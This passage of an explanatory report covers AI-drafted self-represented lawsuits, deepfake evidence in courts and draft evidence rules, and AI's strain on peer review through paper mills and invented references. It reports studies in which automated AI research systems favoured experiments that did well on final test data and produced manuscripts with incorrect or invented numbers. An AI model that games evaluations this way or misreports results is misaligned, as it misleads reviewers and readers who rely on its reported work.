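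Cohen-Sasson scored each complaint on three features of AI prose: even sentence lengths, a varied vocabulary and words that chatbots overuse. The share of freely written complaints with high scores rose by 13.9 percentage points after ChatGPT's release. The rise was 4.3 points for complaints on court-supplied forms, which leave less room for AI prose.

The flagged complaints looked more professional but did no better in court. They had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.0 in freely written complaints from before ChatGPT. Among finished cases, judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others. The flagged cases were also more likely to end before the defendant had answered (47.8% compared with 39.0%). Plaintiffs won 6.4% of the flagged cases that reached a clear judgment and 8.4% of the others, but there were too few such cases for the difference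 to mean much.

This need not contradict Shah and Levy's finding that outcomes have barely changed. Only about one in six of the finished, freely written cases were flagged, so the higher dismissal rate among flagged cases would raise the overall rate by little more than one percentage point. It's also unclear whether AI made these complaints fail. People with weak claims may be more likely to use it, perhaps because lawyers have turned them down. Many recent cases were also still open and might end differently.

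### Is AI the cause?

Neither study shows that AI caused the increase. Everyone got access to the same tools at about the same time, so there is no group without AI to compare with. Shah and Levy say they do not identify a causal effect, but that the pattern is hard to explain without AI.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy blame AI too readily. Filings with and without lawyers began rising in 2021, before ChatGPT, as households came under more financial pressure. Total household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who fall behind on their debts get sued and can't afford lawyers. The critique also says Shah and Levy's own data show self-representation rising from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012, after the financial crisis. The biggest recent jump came in 2025, when federal agencies were withdrawing from cases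 they used to bring on the public's behalf. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, had dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions by that October.

The debt explanation doesn't fit the figures well. If more people were being sued over debts, the number of self-represented defendants should have risen, but it fell. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who can't afford the filing fee, dropped from 42.3% to 35.9%. Financial hardship would normally raise that share. Shah and Levy also cite earlier research in which self-representation stayed stable through the financial crisis, which is hard to reconcile with Georgetown's reading.

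The retreat of federal agencies is a better explanation for part of the rise in 2025, but it can't explain the rise in 2024, because that fiscal year ended before the change of administration. AI seems likely to be a large part of the cause, though how large is still uncertain. The growth is greatest where drafting is the main obstacle, and it has spread across nearly the whole country.

Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* gives some support to Georgetown's doubts about AI detectors. It describes a detector that flagged between 10% and 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. The Stanford researchers then calibrated their method on filings from Charlotin's database, where the invented citations show that AI was involved, and on filings from before ChatGPT. By this measure, signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022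 to more than a third of the Santa Clara complaints they examined in 2026. Shah and Levy's detector flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which suggests that it rarely mistakes human legal writing for AI, though it could still miss a lot of AI text. Their 18% is best treated as a rough estimate, but all three studies show the upward trend.

### Wider access or a heavier burden?

Most of these new plaintiffs believe they have been wronged and are using a tool that makes it easier to put their complaint in the form a court requires, so they are not adversaries. Among the freely written complaints that Cohen-Sasson studied, 79.4% of the flagged ones came from people who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70.2% of the others. That counts against the idea that a few habitual litigants are mass-producing lawsuits.

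Georgetown Law objects to describing self-represented litigants as a burden, since many had no other way into court. More filings can also mean that more people get a remedy, even if the success rate stays the same. Shah and Levy count over 900 settlements a quarter among self-represented cases that finished within 180 days, up from about 390. A settlement isn't always good for the plaintiff, but some of these plaintiffs probably got something they would otherwise have gone without. Cohen-Sasson adds that being heard has value even for those who lose.

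Cohen-Sasson warns, however, that AI may help more people draft filings without giving more of them access to a legal remedy. A person whose well-written complaint fails at the first stage has paid a $405 filing fee, unless the court waived it, and may have spent months on a claim that a lawyer would have advised them to drop.

The extra cases also take up judges' time. Judges have to read self-represented people's filings generously and look past technical faults, which takes longer than reading a lawyer's brief. The courts have kept pace so far, but the figures on finished cases can't show how. Judges and their staff may be working harder, or they may be giving each filing less attention and making more mistakes.

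Shah and Levy see two ways this could get worse. Both sides could keep answering each other with longer and more frequent filings without settling any more disputes. Government agencies, the defendants in many of these cases, could also fall behind, because suing them has become easier while responding has not.

Companies can also use AI to file lawsuits in bulk. Georgetown Law points to debt collectors, a handful of which file most of what it calls predatory debt lawsuits, often expecting to win by default. A federal agency can send a lawyer to contest a weak complaint, but someone sued over a $2,000 credit card bill may never respond, leaving the collector's claim unchallenged.

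## Can courts tell forged recordings and documents from real ones?

Anyone can check whether a citation is real by looking it up, but no database lists every genuine phone call or home video. If someone disputes a recording, the court has to judge whether it is genuine from the recording itself, the people who vouch for it and other evidence about what happened.

### How a recording reaches the jury

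In US federal courts, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party to authenticate an item, which means showing that it is what the party says it is. The standard is low. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that the party needs only enough evidence to support a finding that the item is genuine. The judge asks whether a reasonable jury could find it genuine, and so may have to admit a recording that he or she doubts.

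Testimony from a witness who knows the item is usually enough to authenticate it, and so is proof that the system that made it gives accurate results. Under a companion rule, 902, newspapers, sealed public records and some other items need no witness.

Once the judge admits a recording, the jury decides whether it is genuine and how much it proves. The other side can cross-examine whoever vouched for it, call an expert, or bring evidence that the events never happened. These challenges can expose even a perfect-looking fake, because the people behind it also need a believable account of who made it, when and on what device. But the challenges work only if the other side suspects a forgery and can afford to investigate.

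The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which Furman chairs, proposes changes to these rules. The committee (2026) describes a Virginia case that shows how little evidence authentication can require. In *Burnley v. Valentin*, the defendant said that the voice in a recorded phone call was a deepfake (a realistic AI-made fake). After a hearing, the judge found the recording authenticated because a witness who knew the defendant's voice had identified it. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts rules for the committee, thinks such an identification is not enough when the voice may be cloned, since a good clone can fool people who know the speaker.

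### Few challenges, and an unknown number of fakes

In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, asked all federal trial judges whether anyone in their cases had challenged a photo, video or audio recording as a deepfake. Of the 931 judges who answered (45% of those asked), only 15 had seen such a challenge, and ten of those had seen just one. Together they reported between 24 and 28 challenges in 2024 and 2025.

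The survey's figure of 15 is low, but it measures how often litigants raise the issue, not how many fakes reached federal courts. A judge who admitted a fake that nobody suspected would have answered "no", and some of the challenges probably targeted genuine recordings.

The survey also covered only federal judges, and forgery may be most common elsewhere. Furman expects deepfakes to appear more often in state courts, for example in family cases. The survey didn't ask about written documents either. The Justice Department has been preparing a separate survey of administrative law judges, who decide claims for disability and veterans' benefits, often from people without lawyers. Officials want to know how often these judges see forged papers, such as fake reports or test results, and whether it matters to them if the forger used AI or an ordinary word processor. They hoped to have answers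 by September 2026.

The Center's researchers could trace only four of the disputes that judges mentioned. In one, the expert report alleging AI manipulation arrived too late for the judge to consider it. Another was about a zoomed-in clip of footage the court had already admitted, which isn't a deepfake. The court file had no record of a third.

The fourth was much more serious. A confidential informant in Texas gave the US government false audiovisual evidence, and an innocent person was indicted because of it. The government later had the case dismissed without explaining why, and no judge ruled on whether the evidence was genuine. The details came out in open court in January 2026, when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice.

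Brinsa (2026) points out in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that nobody has established that AI made this evidence, and that nothing in the public record suggests a forensic examination caught it. The case still shows that a forgery can do harm at the grand jury stage, before a court can test it. Federal grand juries hear only the prosecution's side and don't apply the ordinary rules of evidence. A stricter Rule 901 would have made no difference at that stage, because the only people who could check the recording were the investigators who wanted to use it.

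### How well do people spot fakes by looking?

Rule 901 leaves authenticity to human judgment, and a recent experiment suggests people are bad at judging it unaided. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier showed 28 images, videos, audio clips and text passages to 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, and asked which were AI-generated. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), participants did slightly worse than chance overall, performing at chance on images and audio and below chance on video and text.

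Legal training didn't improve participants' accuracy, and they were most confident about the type of material they judged least accurately. They too readily accepted fake images and audio and dismissed genuine video and text.

One or two unusually misleading videos could have pulled the video score below chance (50%), because there were only seven items of each type if they were evenly divided. The experiment therefore can't show that a court would do better to toss a coin. The large number of participants makes it very likely that people misjudge these particular items, but the experiment is much weaker evidence of how they would do with a different set.

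A trial also gives people far more to go on than the participants had, since they saw each item without context, witnesses or an opposing party. In court, somebody has to explain where a recording came from. Some judges in the federal survey said they would look for facts that contradict a recording, such as evidence that a man had never visited the place where it shows him. Such evidence is equally useful however realistic the fake is.

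The experiment is a better guide to situations where those aids are missing, such as a case that nobody defends, a judge watching disputed footage alone, or a hearing like the one in *Burnley*, where the decision rests on whether a voice sounds right. Knowing the speaker may help a witness somewhat in that last situation. Capra argues that judges will get better at spotting fakes because, unlike jurors, they see many cases. That seems optimistic, since fewer than 2% of the surveyed judges have met a deepfake challenge, and few are likely to find out later whether they were right.

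### A crude fake that a court caught

The best-known deepfake that a US court has caught was easy to spot. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California civil case from 2025, the plaintiffs submitted two videos that appeared to show a witness giving a statement. The court compared them with another video of the witness and found that the accent, gestures and expressions were very different. The speech was flat and robotic, and the mouth movements didn't match the words. A photograph supposedly from a doorbell camera showed a man in colour against a black-and-white background.

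The court dismissed the case to punish the plaintiffs and deter others. It was also suspicious of other evidence they had submitted, but wrote that it lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine it. Capra calls the videos one of the worst deepfakes ever. *Mendones* therefore shows that courts punish fakes they recognise, but not that they would recognise a good one. Software can't reliably identify fakes for them either. OpenAI has warned that courts may have no dependable way to spot deepfakes, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

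### Calling genuine evidence fake

Deepfakes also help dishonest parties dismiss genuine evidence as an AI fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. This takes less effort than forgery, since the party only has to make the accusation.

Courts have mostly rejected unsupported claims that evidence was faked. In *State v. Amyda*, an Iowa woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, clothes and body, and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. Police never found the device that recorded the video and couldn't establish the file's history. The defence suggested that the video might be a deepfake, but relied on publicity about the technology and had no evidence about this video.

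*Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) reports that the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the conviction in October 2026. The court held that the woman's detailed testimony was enough to authenticate the video and that speculation didn't raise a genuine question about the video's authenticity. The defendant had been able to tell the jury that the video was fake, but the jury convicted him.

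New York's highest court took a very different approach in February 2026 in *Matter of M.S.*, a family court case involving videos that appeared to show an adult having sex with a child. The furniture and other details matched the real room. The court held, four to three, that this wasn't enough to authenticate the videos, partly because most fake videos are built from details of real places. The majority also noted that someone with technical skills had had custody of the videos.

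The dissenting judges objected that no evidence supported the deepfake claim, and that anyone could now force an opponent to disprove a similar one. The majority had reason to be cautious, because a matching room is weaker evidence than a victim who identifies her own body and her attacker's tattoo, and an AI system can copy a room from a photograph. But the dissenting judges also have a point. If the videos were genuine, the family court lost direct evidence of child abuse because of an unsubstantiated possibility.

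It can also take a lot of work to defeat an unsupported claim that a recording is fake. In *DeMissie v. Ford*, a man suing a Las Vegas casino said that police and casino footage contained words he had never said. He pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the video. The judge rejected the claim after watching the footage and receiving a sworn statement from a police systems administrator and a report from the casino's forensic analyst. Someone relying on a phone recording in a custody dispute often can't afford an analyst.

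Judges already have ways to limit these tactics. They can exclude evidence that shows only how easy faking is. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld a judge's decision to exclude a demonstration of how to fake a text message. Judges can also control what lawyers say. In 2021 a federal judge in New York overturned a judgment in favor of a defendant whose lawyer had told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

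Judges don't always use these powers. In *United States v. Martinez*, a California wiretap case, the judge refused a defendant's request to inspect the recording equipment for signs of fabrication, but left him free to argue to the jury that the recording was fabricated. That worries Capra, who wants judges to stop unsupported claims before jurors hear them. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier found that people are too ready to dismiss genuine video, which suggests that some jurors would be receptive to such claims.

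Canadian lawyer Kyla Lee reports in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (2026) that new guidance similarly advises judges in Canada neither to accept a deepfake claim just because the technology exists nor to dismiss it without consideration. She describes an Ontario case in which the court accepted that deepfakes are improving but rejected unsupported claims about police body-camera footage.

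These rulings suggest that the liar's dividend has been small so far, at least when judges decide. They can't show how often a prosecutor drops a case, or a plaintiff accepts a lower settlement, because the other side threatens to call a recording fake.

### When everyone knows the video is AI

A synthetic video can affect a decision even when the court knows it is synthetic. In *State v. Horcasitas*, an Arizona jury convicted a man of manslaughter for shooting someone during a confrontation at a traffic light. At his sentencing, the victim's family played a video in which an AI recreation of the victim forgave his killer. The victim's sister had imagined the words, and the family disclosed the use of AI. The judge praised the video, called it genuine and treated the forgiveness as coming from the victim's heart. He then sentenced the man to 10.5 years.

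In September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but ordered a new sentencing (Brown, 2026, *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*). The court allowed the real footage in the video but found the synthetic part unreliable because it presented the sister's words as the victim's own, and disclosing that it was synthetic didn't fix this. The court couldn't tell exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but it found that the judge's reliance on it made the sentencing fundamentally unfair.

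The family hid nothing, so this wasn't forgery. It is closer to out-arguing, though the family may simply have wanted to honour their relative. The defendant had every reason to object but didn't at the sentencing. So an opponent may not challenge a new kind of evidence the first time it appears, even with good reason to.

### Draft Rule 901(c)

Furman's committee has been working on deepfakes since 2023. Its draft of new Rule 901(c) would change what happens when a party claims that generative AI fabricated all or part of an item of evidence.

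1. The challenger must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the item is fake. Saying that it could be a deepfake isn't enough, and without more the ordinary Rule 901 standard applies.
2. If the challenger succeeds, the burden shifts to the party offering the item, who must convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. Otherwise the jury doesn't see it.
3. If the judge admits the item, the challenger can still try to persuade the jury that it is fake.

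The challenger would normally have to give notice before trial so the other side has time to respond. The rule would also cover newspapers and other items that currently need no witness.

The shift in the burden matters most in doubtful cases. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40% chance that a recording is genuine, but a believable witness says she recognises the voice. Under the current rule, the recording goes to the jury because a reasonable juror could trust the witness. Under the draft, once the challenger produced enough evidence of fakery, the judge would have to exclude the recording. If the judge's estimates are accurate, excluding ten such recordings would keep out six fakes and four genuine ones.

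Capra told the committee that the draft would have changed the results in both *Burnley* and *Matter of M.S.* In *Burnley*, he considered the deepfake challenge credible, so a witness who recognised the voice would no longer have been enough. In *Matter of M.S.*, the New York case, an unsupported suspicion wouldn't have triggered the stricter test.

The hardest part to get right is what evidence the challenger must produce. Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department asked how anyone could produce it if AI fakes are undetectable. Capra replied that the evidence can come from the circumstances, such as which device held the file or how the file fits with genuine ones. Furman thought a defendant's sworn statement that he isn't the person in the video might be enough.

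If a sworn denial is enough to trigger the stricter test, a guilty defendant can trigger it by lying under oath. But if the rule requires more, it may not help an innocent person who knows that a recording is fake but can't prove it. Judges seem likely to require little evidence. Of 679 who described what they would require, 42% wanted some minimal evidence, such as a sworn statement, 35% would accept a reasoned argument, and only 3% would insist on an expert.

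Another difficulty is that the draft covers only generative AI, and a challenger may know that a recording is false without knowing how it was made. The Texas recording led to an indictment and then a conviction for obstruction, and it still isn't clear whether AI was involved. Furman raised the possibility of covering every kind of fake. Capra was reluctant because this would unsettle established law in other areas, such as the authentication of social media posts.

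### Draft Rule 707

The committee has a separate draft, Rule 707, for evidence that everyone agrees came from AI. One example is the output of a facial recognition program, presented by an employee who ran the software but doesn't know how it works. The dispute in such cases is over whether the output is correct, and the opposing side can't cross-examine a program.

In federal court, a human expert's opinion must be useful to the jury, rest on sufficient facts, and come from reliable methods properly applied. A party might currently avoid these requirements by presenting an AI system's conclusion without an expert. Draft Rule 707 would apply the same requirements to the AI output. Under the latest draft, the party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reached its result, but in exceptional cases other proof, such as convincing validation studies, could be enough.

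Neither draft would address a video like the one in *Horcasitas*, because the family didn't present it as real footage and the video didn't offer the kind of conclusion an expert would give.

### Should the rules change now?

In May 2026 the committee postponed action on both drafts and planned a symposium with technology experts and trial lawyers (Overley, 2026, *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*). The symposium was to consider whether the rules are needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. The committee scheduled its autumn meeting for 15 October.

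Neither draft has become law, and the project seems to be losing momentum. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes an effort held up by concerns about burdens on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and the definition of AI, with officials "inching toward mothballing" it. The committee that oversees Furman's committee next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PRIA's *Watch-Only Meeting on Court Evidence Rules Set for May*.

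The main argument for waiting to adopt a new rule is that few judges have encountered the problem. Some committee members also think existing rules can handle it, since courts have long dealt with forged signatures and edited photographs. They point out that presenting fake evidence is already a crime. Shapiro warned that a special rule might encourage deepfake claims, delay trials and force prosecutors to hire experts routinely. Judges who had faced such challenges were also less likely to want a new rule (5 of 15, or 33%) than those who had not (55%).

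Supporters of acting now say the rules change too slowly to wait. Furman told the committee in May that even if it published Rule 901(c) that summer, the rule couldn't take effect before December 2028. He accepted that holding a symposium first would add another year. He also argued that AI fakes differ from older forgeries because they are very easy to make, very hard to detect, and jurors struggle to disregard a recording of someone doing something. Many states model their evidence rules on the federal ones, so a federal delay could affect the family courts where he expects more deepfakes.

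The small number of challenges is weak evidence that courts can safely wait, because it doesn't include successful fakes. *Amyda* is better evidence, because the Iowa courts dealt with an unsupported claim of fakery much as the draft rule would have required, without a new rule. But they didn't have to decide what happens when a challenger has real evidence of fakery. The current standard looks too weak for that case, because a recording can still reach the jury on the word of a witness whom the fake may have fooled. The committee has compromised by keeping a finished draft ready in case the problem grows. This avoids a premature rule, but the committee would still need public comments and several approvals before it could use the draft.

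Even a well-designed Rule 901(c) would not protect against forgery in undefended cases, such as unanswered debt claims, because its stricter test applies only if someone challenges the evidence.

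## Can peer review withstand paper mills and mass-produced manuscripts?

Peer reviewers judge a written account of research they did not witness. They usually see the methods, the figures and a summary of the results, but not the raw data. An author who invented the data can describe them as clearly as one who collected them. Reviewers can ask for more detail, but they are unpaid, have only a few hours and, unlike an opposing party in court, gain nothing by exposing a fraud.

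*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined two AI systems that do machine-learning research from the first idea to the written paper. Both favoured experiments that had done well on the final test data, which makes a method look better than it is. The researchers then had a language model judge whether papers contained this or three other kinds of flaw. Working from the paper alone, it was right 51% of the time, about as good as guessing. With the code and the logs of the whole process, it was right 74% of the time. A later version of the study found a similar gap (53.7% against 81.5%), according to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026). A human expert might do better than the language model, but even an expert can't find an experiment that the paper doesn't mention.

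### Fraud before chatbots

Paper mills were in business long before ChatGPT. *A call for research to address the threat of paper mills* notes that researchers have discussed them since 2013, and cites an estimate that they produced between 2% and 46% of the manuscripts journals received from 2019 to 2021, though that range is too wide to be much use as a measurement.

*The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025), a study by a Northwestern University team, examines traces of organised fraud in public records. The team first looked at editors at PLOS ONE, a large general journal that names the editor who accepted each paper. For each editor, they counted the papers that the journal later retracted or critics questioned on the website PubPeer, and compared the count with what chance would produce. They flagged 45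 editors, including some whose own submissions kept going to other flagged editors. These 45 were 0.25% of the journal's editors and handled 1.3% of its articles, but 30.2% of the articles it later retracted. More than half of the 45 editors had also written papers that PLOS ONE retracted.

A statistical flag doesn't prove that a particular editor did anything wrong, but carelessness alone is an unlikely explanation because one group of editors sent most of their own papers to each other. A complicit editor can accept a paper whatever the reviewers think. Almost no fakes are caught in that case, so it hardly matters how cheap or convincing they are.

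The team also mapped 2,213 papers that shared images with other papers, which implies that the research didn't happen as described. Papers with the same images mostly came out around the same time and from the same publishers, as one would expect from mass production. Only 2.3% of the 2,213 papers appeared in 2022 or later, so AI chatbots could have helped write very few of them. Journals had retracted 34.1% of the papers.

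One business openly advertised guaranteed publication, and its list of journals grew from 14 in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. Scopus, a major journal index, later dropped a third of the indexed journals on the 2020 list, compared with 0.5% of all the journals it covered. The business replaced the dropped journals with others. Journals on the list published many papers far outside their subject, such as one about roasting hazelnuts in a journal about HIV/AIDS care, which an HIV specialist is unlikely to have reviewed.

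Richardson and colleagues estimated the growth of paper mills by combining experts' lists of suspected mill papers. The experts had found these papers mostly by searching for unexpected similarities between papers. The combined list has 32,786 papers. The yearly number of suspected mill papers has doubled about every 1.5 years, while retractions have doubled every 3.3 years and all scientific papers every 15. At those rates, over six years suspected mill papers would grow 16-fold, retractions about 3.5-fold, and total output by about a third.

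These growth rates are rough because experts can only list what they have looked for, and they have been looking harder. Richardson (2025) also warns that the list over-represents some fields and years, and that "paper mill" has no standard definition. The true total is probably much larger than the list. The team estimates that there may be 100 times as many mill papers as it identified, according to Zimmer (2025) in *The New York Times*, which would mean over 3 million. That figure comes from a statistical model fitted to a skewed sample, so it could be far off. Even if harder searching explains much of the growth, experts have been flagging suspect papers faster than journals have retracted them.

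### Real data, formulaic papers

AI has also made it easier to mass-produce manuscripts without inventing data. For its NHANES health survey, the US government examines and interviews around 10,000 people in each two-year round and publishes the results for anyone to use. The latest round covers more than 700 variables, which free software can extract and analyse.

Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, found 341 papers in 147 journals that used this survey to link a single factor to a single health condition. Journals published about four such papers a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

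Such papers can easily be wrong even though the data are genuine. Scientists conventionally call a link statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that strong less than 5% of the time. Someone who tested 700 variables unrelated to a disease would expect about 35 to appear significantly linked to it. If separate papers each report one of these links, every paper looks sound to its reviewers.

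The problem is visible only when someone compares the papers. Suchak and colleagues found 28 papers that each linked depression to a factor, almost always a different one. When they applied a standard correction, which requires stronger evidence when researchers test many factors, only 13 of the 28 links remained statistically significant. They acknowledge that the number of tests to correct for is debatable, so 13 is not an exact count of the true findings. They also checked 14 papers about one measure of inflammation, and ten had used only some of the available survey years. A reviewer who sees only the paper can't tell whether the author had a good reason for this or tried several ranges of years and kept the one that gave the desired result.

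The study doesn't show that AI wrote these papers. The increase began in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that November, so authors must have written nearly all of that year's papers without it. The data-extraction software probably started the growth, and authors then probably used language models for much of the writing, which was the work that remained. Local incentives seem to matter too. From 2021 to 2024, 292 of 316 papers had a primary author based in China, compared with 2 of 25 before that. Suchak and colleagues suggest that career pressure there could explain this, or that a few small groups could be producing very large numbers of papers.

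Their search was deliberately narrow. In PubMed, the main index of medical research, the number of papers of any kind that mention the survey rose from 4,926 in 2023 to 7,876 in 2024. Many of those are presumably good research, but someone had to review them all. A companion article, *More science friction for less science fiction* (Byrne and Stender, 2025), mentions reports that similar manuscripts have overwhelmed procedures at some journals.

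### Who reads the extra manuscripts?

*Organization Science*, a leading management journal, has published an unusually detailed record of its own rise in submissions. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used the Pangram AI-text detector to score the abstracts of all first submissions since January 2021, nearly 7,000 of them. Submissions were 42% higher in the two years to November 2025 than in the previous two years. The earlier period includes most of ChatGPT's first year, so the comparison may understate the change.

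The number of manuscripts with little or no AI writing fell after ChatGPT's release, so those with more AI writing account for all of the growth in submissions. This doesn't prove that AI caused the growth, because authors who would have submitted anyway also started using it. Gartenberg and colleagues have better evidence from business schools. They identified 48 schools that had published more in certain prestigious journals after a ranking began to count those journals, and compared them with 48 similar schools that had responded less. Submissions with AI writing and total submissions both rose more at the schools that had responded strongly. Their measure of incentives is noisy, as they acknowledge, but the result is consistent with people using AI to write more papers where careers depend on the number published.

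The editors mostly rejected heavily AI-written manuscripts, and did much of this before involving outside reviewers.

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions since ChatGPT's release | Rejected without outside review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

The editors probably judged the manuscripts on quality, without knowing which ones AI had written. Moderate use of AI did no visible harm. The 15–30% group did slightly better, but that could be chance. Heavy use seems to be more a sign of weaker work than a cause of it. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared manuscripts by the same author, the amount of AI writing no longer made a significant difference to the decision.

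These results are evidence against the idea that fluent AI prose will get weak papers through peer review. The average abstract was harder to read in January 2026 than in January 2021, scoring 1.28 standard deviations lower on a standard readability scale, and AI-written abstracts had more jargon and longer words. But rejecting manuscripts takes time, and some still reach reviewers. Manuscripts scoring above 30% made up 18% of the papers sent out for review and only 11% of the invitations to revise. Gartenberg and colleagues write that their human effort has protected the process so far, "but the humans are getting tired."

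Prestigious journals with several layers of editors are better prepared than most for paper mills and mass-produced manuscripts. On the ScholarOne platform, submissions to the smallest journals grew by 81% in a year, while submissions to the largest grew by only 20%, according to Dahl. The contrast is less dramatic than it looks, because the smallest journals are those that received fewer than 15 manuscripts a quarter in 2025, so an 81% rise means at most about 12 more each a quarter. This group also includes new journals and journals that had an unusually quiet quarter, many of which would have grown anyway. Still, 12 extra manuscripts a quarter are a real burden for a part-time editor with no staff.

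Editors across the platform rejected 72% more papers without review in 2025 than in 2022, while the total number of decisions rose by 43%. They made 1.69 such rejections for every acceptance in 2022 and 2.49 in 2025. Dahl takes this as a sign that editors are catching more weak work, but the figures are also consistent with editors reading less carefully and turning away some good papers.

### Invented references in published papers

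Invented references are as easy to look up as invented court cases, so published papers give a rough indication of how often anyone does.

Three to five experts reviewed each paper at NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest AI conferences. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) still found invented references in at least 53 of the 5,290 accepted papers (1%). *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 such papers at three leading language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent event. Numbers are smaller in other fields but also rising. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counted three invented references in a computing education conference's 2025 proceedings and 17 in its 2026 proceedings.

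Invented references have also become more common in medicine. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues checked 97.1 million references in open-access biomedical papers and reported in *The Lancet* that 4,046 of them, in 2,810 papers, didn't exist. In 2023 about one paper in 2,828 had an invented reference. The figure for 2025 was one in 458, and by early 2026 (January and most of February) it had reached one in 277, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

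Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported much higher numbers in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They tried to match the titles of 111 million references to real publications. Some references always fail to match because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the researchers used the failure rate from before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess was about one reference in 370 in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, and one in 52 on SSRN, a server for papers in social science and law. They estimated 146,932 invented references for 2025 across the four collections they studied.

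Zhao and colleagues estimated that PubMed Central gained 8,140 fake references in August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz's team found in the archive's open-access papers over more than three years. Much of the gap must come from differences in method. Topaz's audit left out references without a PubMed identifier and didn't measure how many fakes it missed, according to Practical Neurology. Zhao and colleagues' estimate could include real sources that have become harder to match, although they consider their total a lower bound. The size of the problem is therefore very uncertain, but both studies found a steep rise from about the middle of 2024.

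Zhao and colleagues also tested two of the filters. They obtained nearly 31,000 manuscripts that moderators had rejected from arXiv, the main server for physics and computer science papers that haven't yet been peer reviewed. Rejected manuscripts had 4.5 times as many invented references as accepted ones, but 78.8% of invented references were still in manuscripts the moderators accepted. The moderators weren't trying to check references, and submissions had grown very fast.

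The researchers traced 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references through to their published versions, where 85.3% of the invented references remained. This shows that reviewing, editing and typesetting a paper rarely remove an invented reference. The figure leaves out preprints that journals rejected, so it doesn't quite measure how many fake references journals miss.

Most of these authors were probably careless rather than dishonest. About 91% of the papers that Topaz's team flagged had only one or two invented references, and Zhao and colleagues found such references spread thinly across many otherwise ordinary papers. One bad reference needn't affect a paper's results. But CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that 60% of the 30 references checked in a 2025 paper on a surgical technique were made up. Topaz's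 team also found patterns that suggest paper mills, such as two authors who appeared together on 11 affected papers in a single journal.

Reviewers have less reason than opposing lawyers to look up references, and may reasonably prefer to spend their time on the methods. Reviewers who examine the methods well might catch invented results even if they miss fake references. But experiments on images suggest that they would often miss invented results too.

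### Can experts recognise a fabricated result?

Much of the evidence in biology papers consists of photographs. In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026) showed 104 images to 24 researchers with PhDs who regularly review manuscripts. Half were genuine images from published studies, and half were AI-altered versions that showed a different experimental result. The images were of two common kinds, western blots (bands that show how much of a protein a sample contains) and photographs of tumours.

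The reviewers were right 50.5% of the time. They called 38.5% of the altered images fake, and also 38.5% of the genuine ones. If a journal had rejected every image they doubted, the proportion of altered images among those it accepted would not have changed.

The test was difficult for the reviewers in some ways. Luo, Tang and colleagues used only the AI images that had come out well, and gave the reviewers no training. An actual reviewer also has the rest of the paper and might notice that a result makes no biological sense. But these reviewers knew they were looking for fakes, and someone reading an ordinary manuscript usually isn't looking for them. The result covers only two types of image, but a paper's conclusion often depends on images of these types.

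Reviewers have similar trouble telling whether AI wrote a text. In *Confidence without consensus*, reviewers couldn't reliably distinguish AI-written urology abstracts from human ones, and those who felt confident did no better. This matters less than the image result, since an AI-written abstract can describe sound research.

AI-generated papers have also passed real peer review. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* describes a trial in which researchers submitted three such manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah list AI-generated papers accepted at ICLR workshops that year and at the main conference of ACL, a leading language-technology event. People helped to varying degrees, such as by choosing the most promising drafts. The acceptances mean that reviewers can't count on an AI-generated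 paper looking amateurish. They don't show that reviewers approve fabrications, because the systems had actually run the experiments these papers reported. But the numbers in an AI-generated paper may still be wrong. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* cites a test of one such system in which four of seven manuscripts contained incorrect or invented numbers.

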